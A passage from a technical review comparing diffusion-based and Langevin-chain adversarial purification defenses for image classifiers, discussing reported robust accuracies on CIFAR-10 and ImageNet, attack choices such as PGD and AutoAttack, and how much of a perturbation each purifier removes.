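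On CIFAR-10, NADD had 90.2% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients, the latter almost 4 points above Lee and Kim's eight-round method. With 512 test images, each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about 4 points, so the advantage may be small. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 42.2% for the eight-round method. But they measured their own figure with AutoAttack, while the older one comes from PGD, which Lee and Kim had found to be the stronger attack on diffusion purifiers. The speedup is clearer, from 47 seconds per ImageNet image to 1.1.

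### What carries over to Langevin chains

Denoising purifiers also erase narrow directions of image space more thoroughly than broad ones. Suppose clean images have spread s along a direction, and the denoiser draws correctly from all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. In the bowl-shaped case, the share of an offset that survives is

s² / (s² + σ²).

The next table compares this with a 1,500-step Langevin chain at τ = 0.01, again with pixel values from 0 to 1:

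| Spread s | 100 forward steps (σ ≈ 0.17) | 200 forward steps (σ ≈ 0.36) | 1,500 Langevin steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.0006 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

In narrow directions, the Langevin chain removes far more of the perturbation than a denoising purifier does, because the chain's offset shrinks exponentially. In broad directions, the two formulas nearly agree if σ² equals the chain's running time t, so a perturbation there is a problem for both kinds of purifier. When σ² equals t, 100 forward steps match about 580 Langevin steps, and 200 match about 2,600.

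Langevin and diffusion purifiers lose the image's class in different ways. A Langevin chain keeps the same noise level throughout, so its risk of crossing into another class builds up with each step. A diffusion purifier adds all its noise at once, which can immediately hide the difference between two classes. Its risk therefore depends mostly on the noise level, and extra denoising steps mainly make the reverse process more accurate. Lee and Kim found that, at a fixed noise level, more denoising steps in the defense improved robustness. In a Langevin chain, the number of steps K controls both how much of the input is erased and how long the chain has to settle. The noise level at which the class abruptly changes in a diffusion purifier therefore can't be converted into a maximum number of Langevin steps.

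Nie and colleagues tried both kinds of sampling with one network. Langevin sampling gave 87.4% clean accuracy and 38.5% robust accuracy, compared with 89.0% and 70.6% for diffusion. They suggest that Langevin sampling did worse because it used only the slope for almost noiseless images, whereas diffusion uses a slope suited to each noise level. This comparison is weak evidence about the EBM of Hill and colleagues, whose training prepared it for long chains at a single noise level. The attack may also have exaggerated the gap. In the same experiment, a version of DiffPure that denoises without fresh noise had 39.9% robust accuracy, 31 points less than the ordinary version. Lee and Kim attacked both versions using direct gradients and measured 36.0% without fresh noise and 46.8% for the ordinary version, a difference of 11 points.
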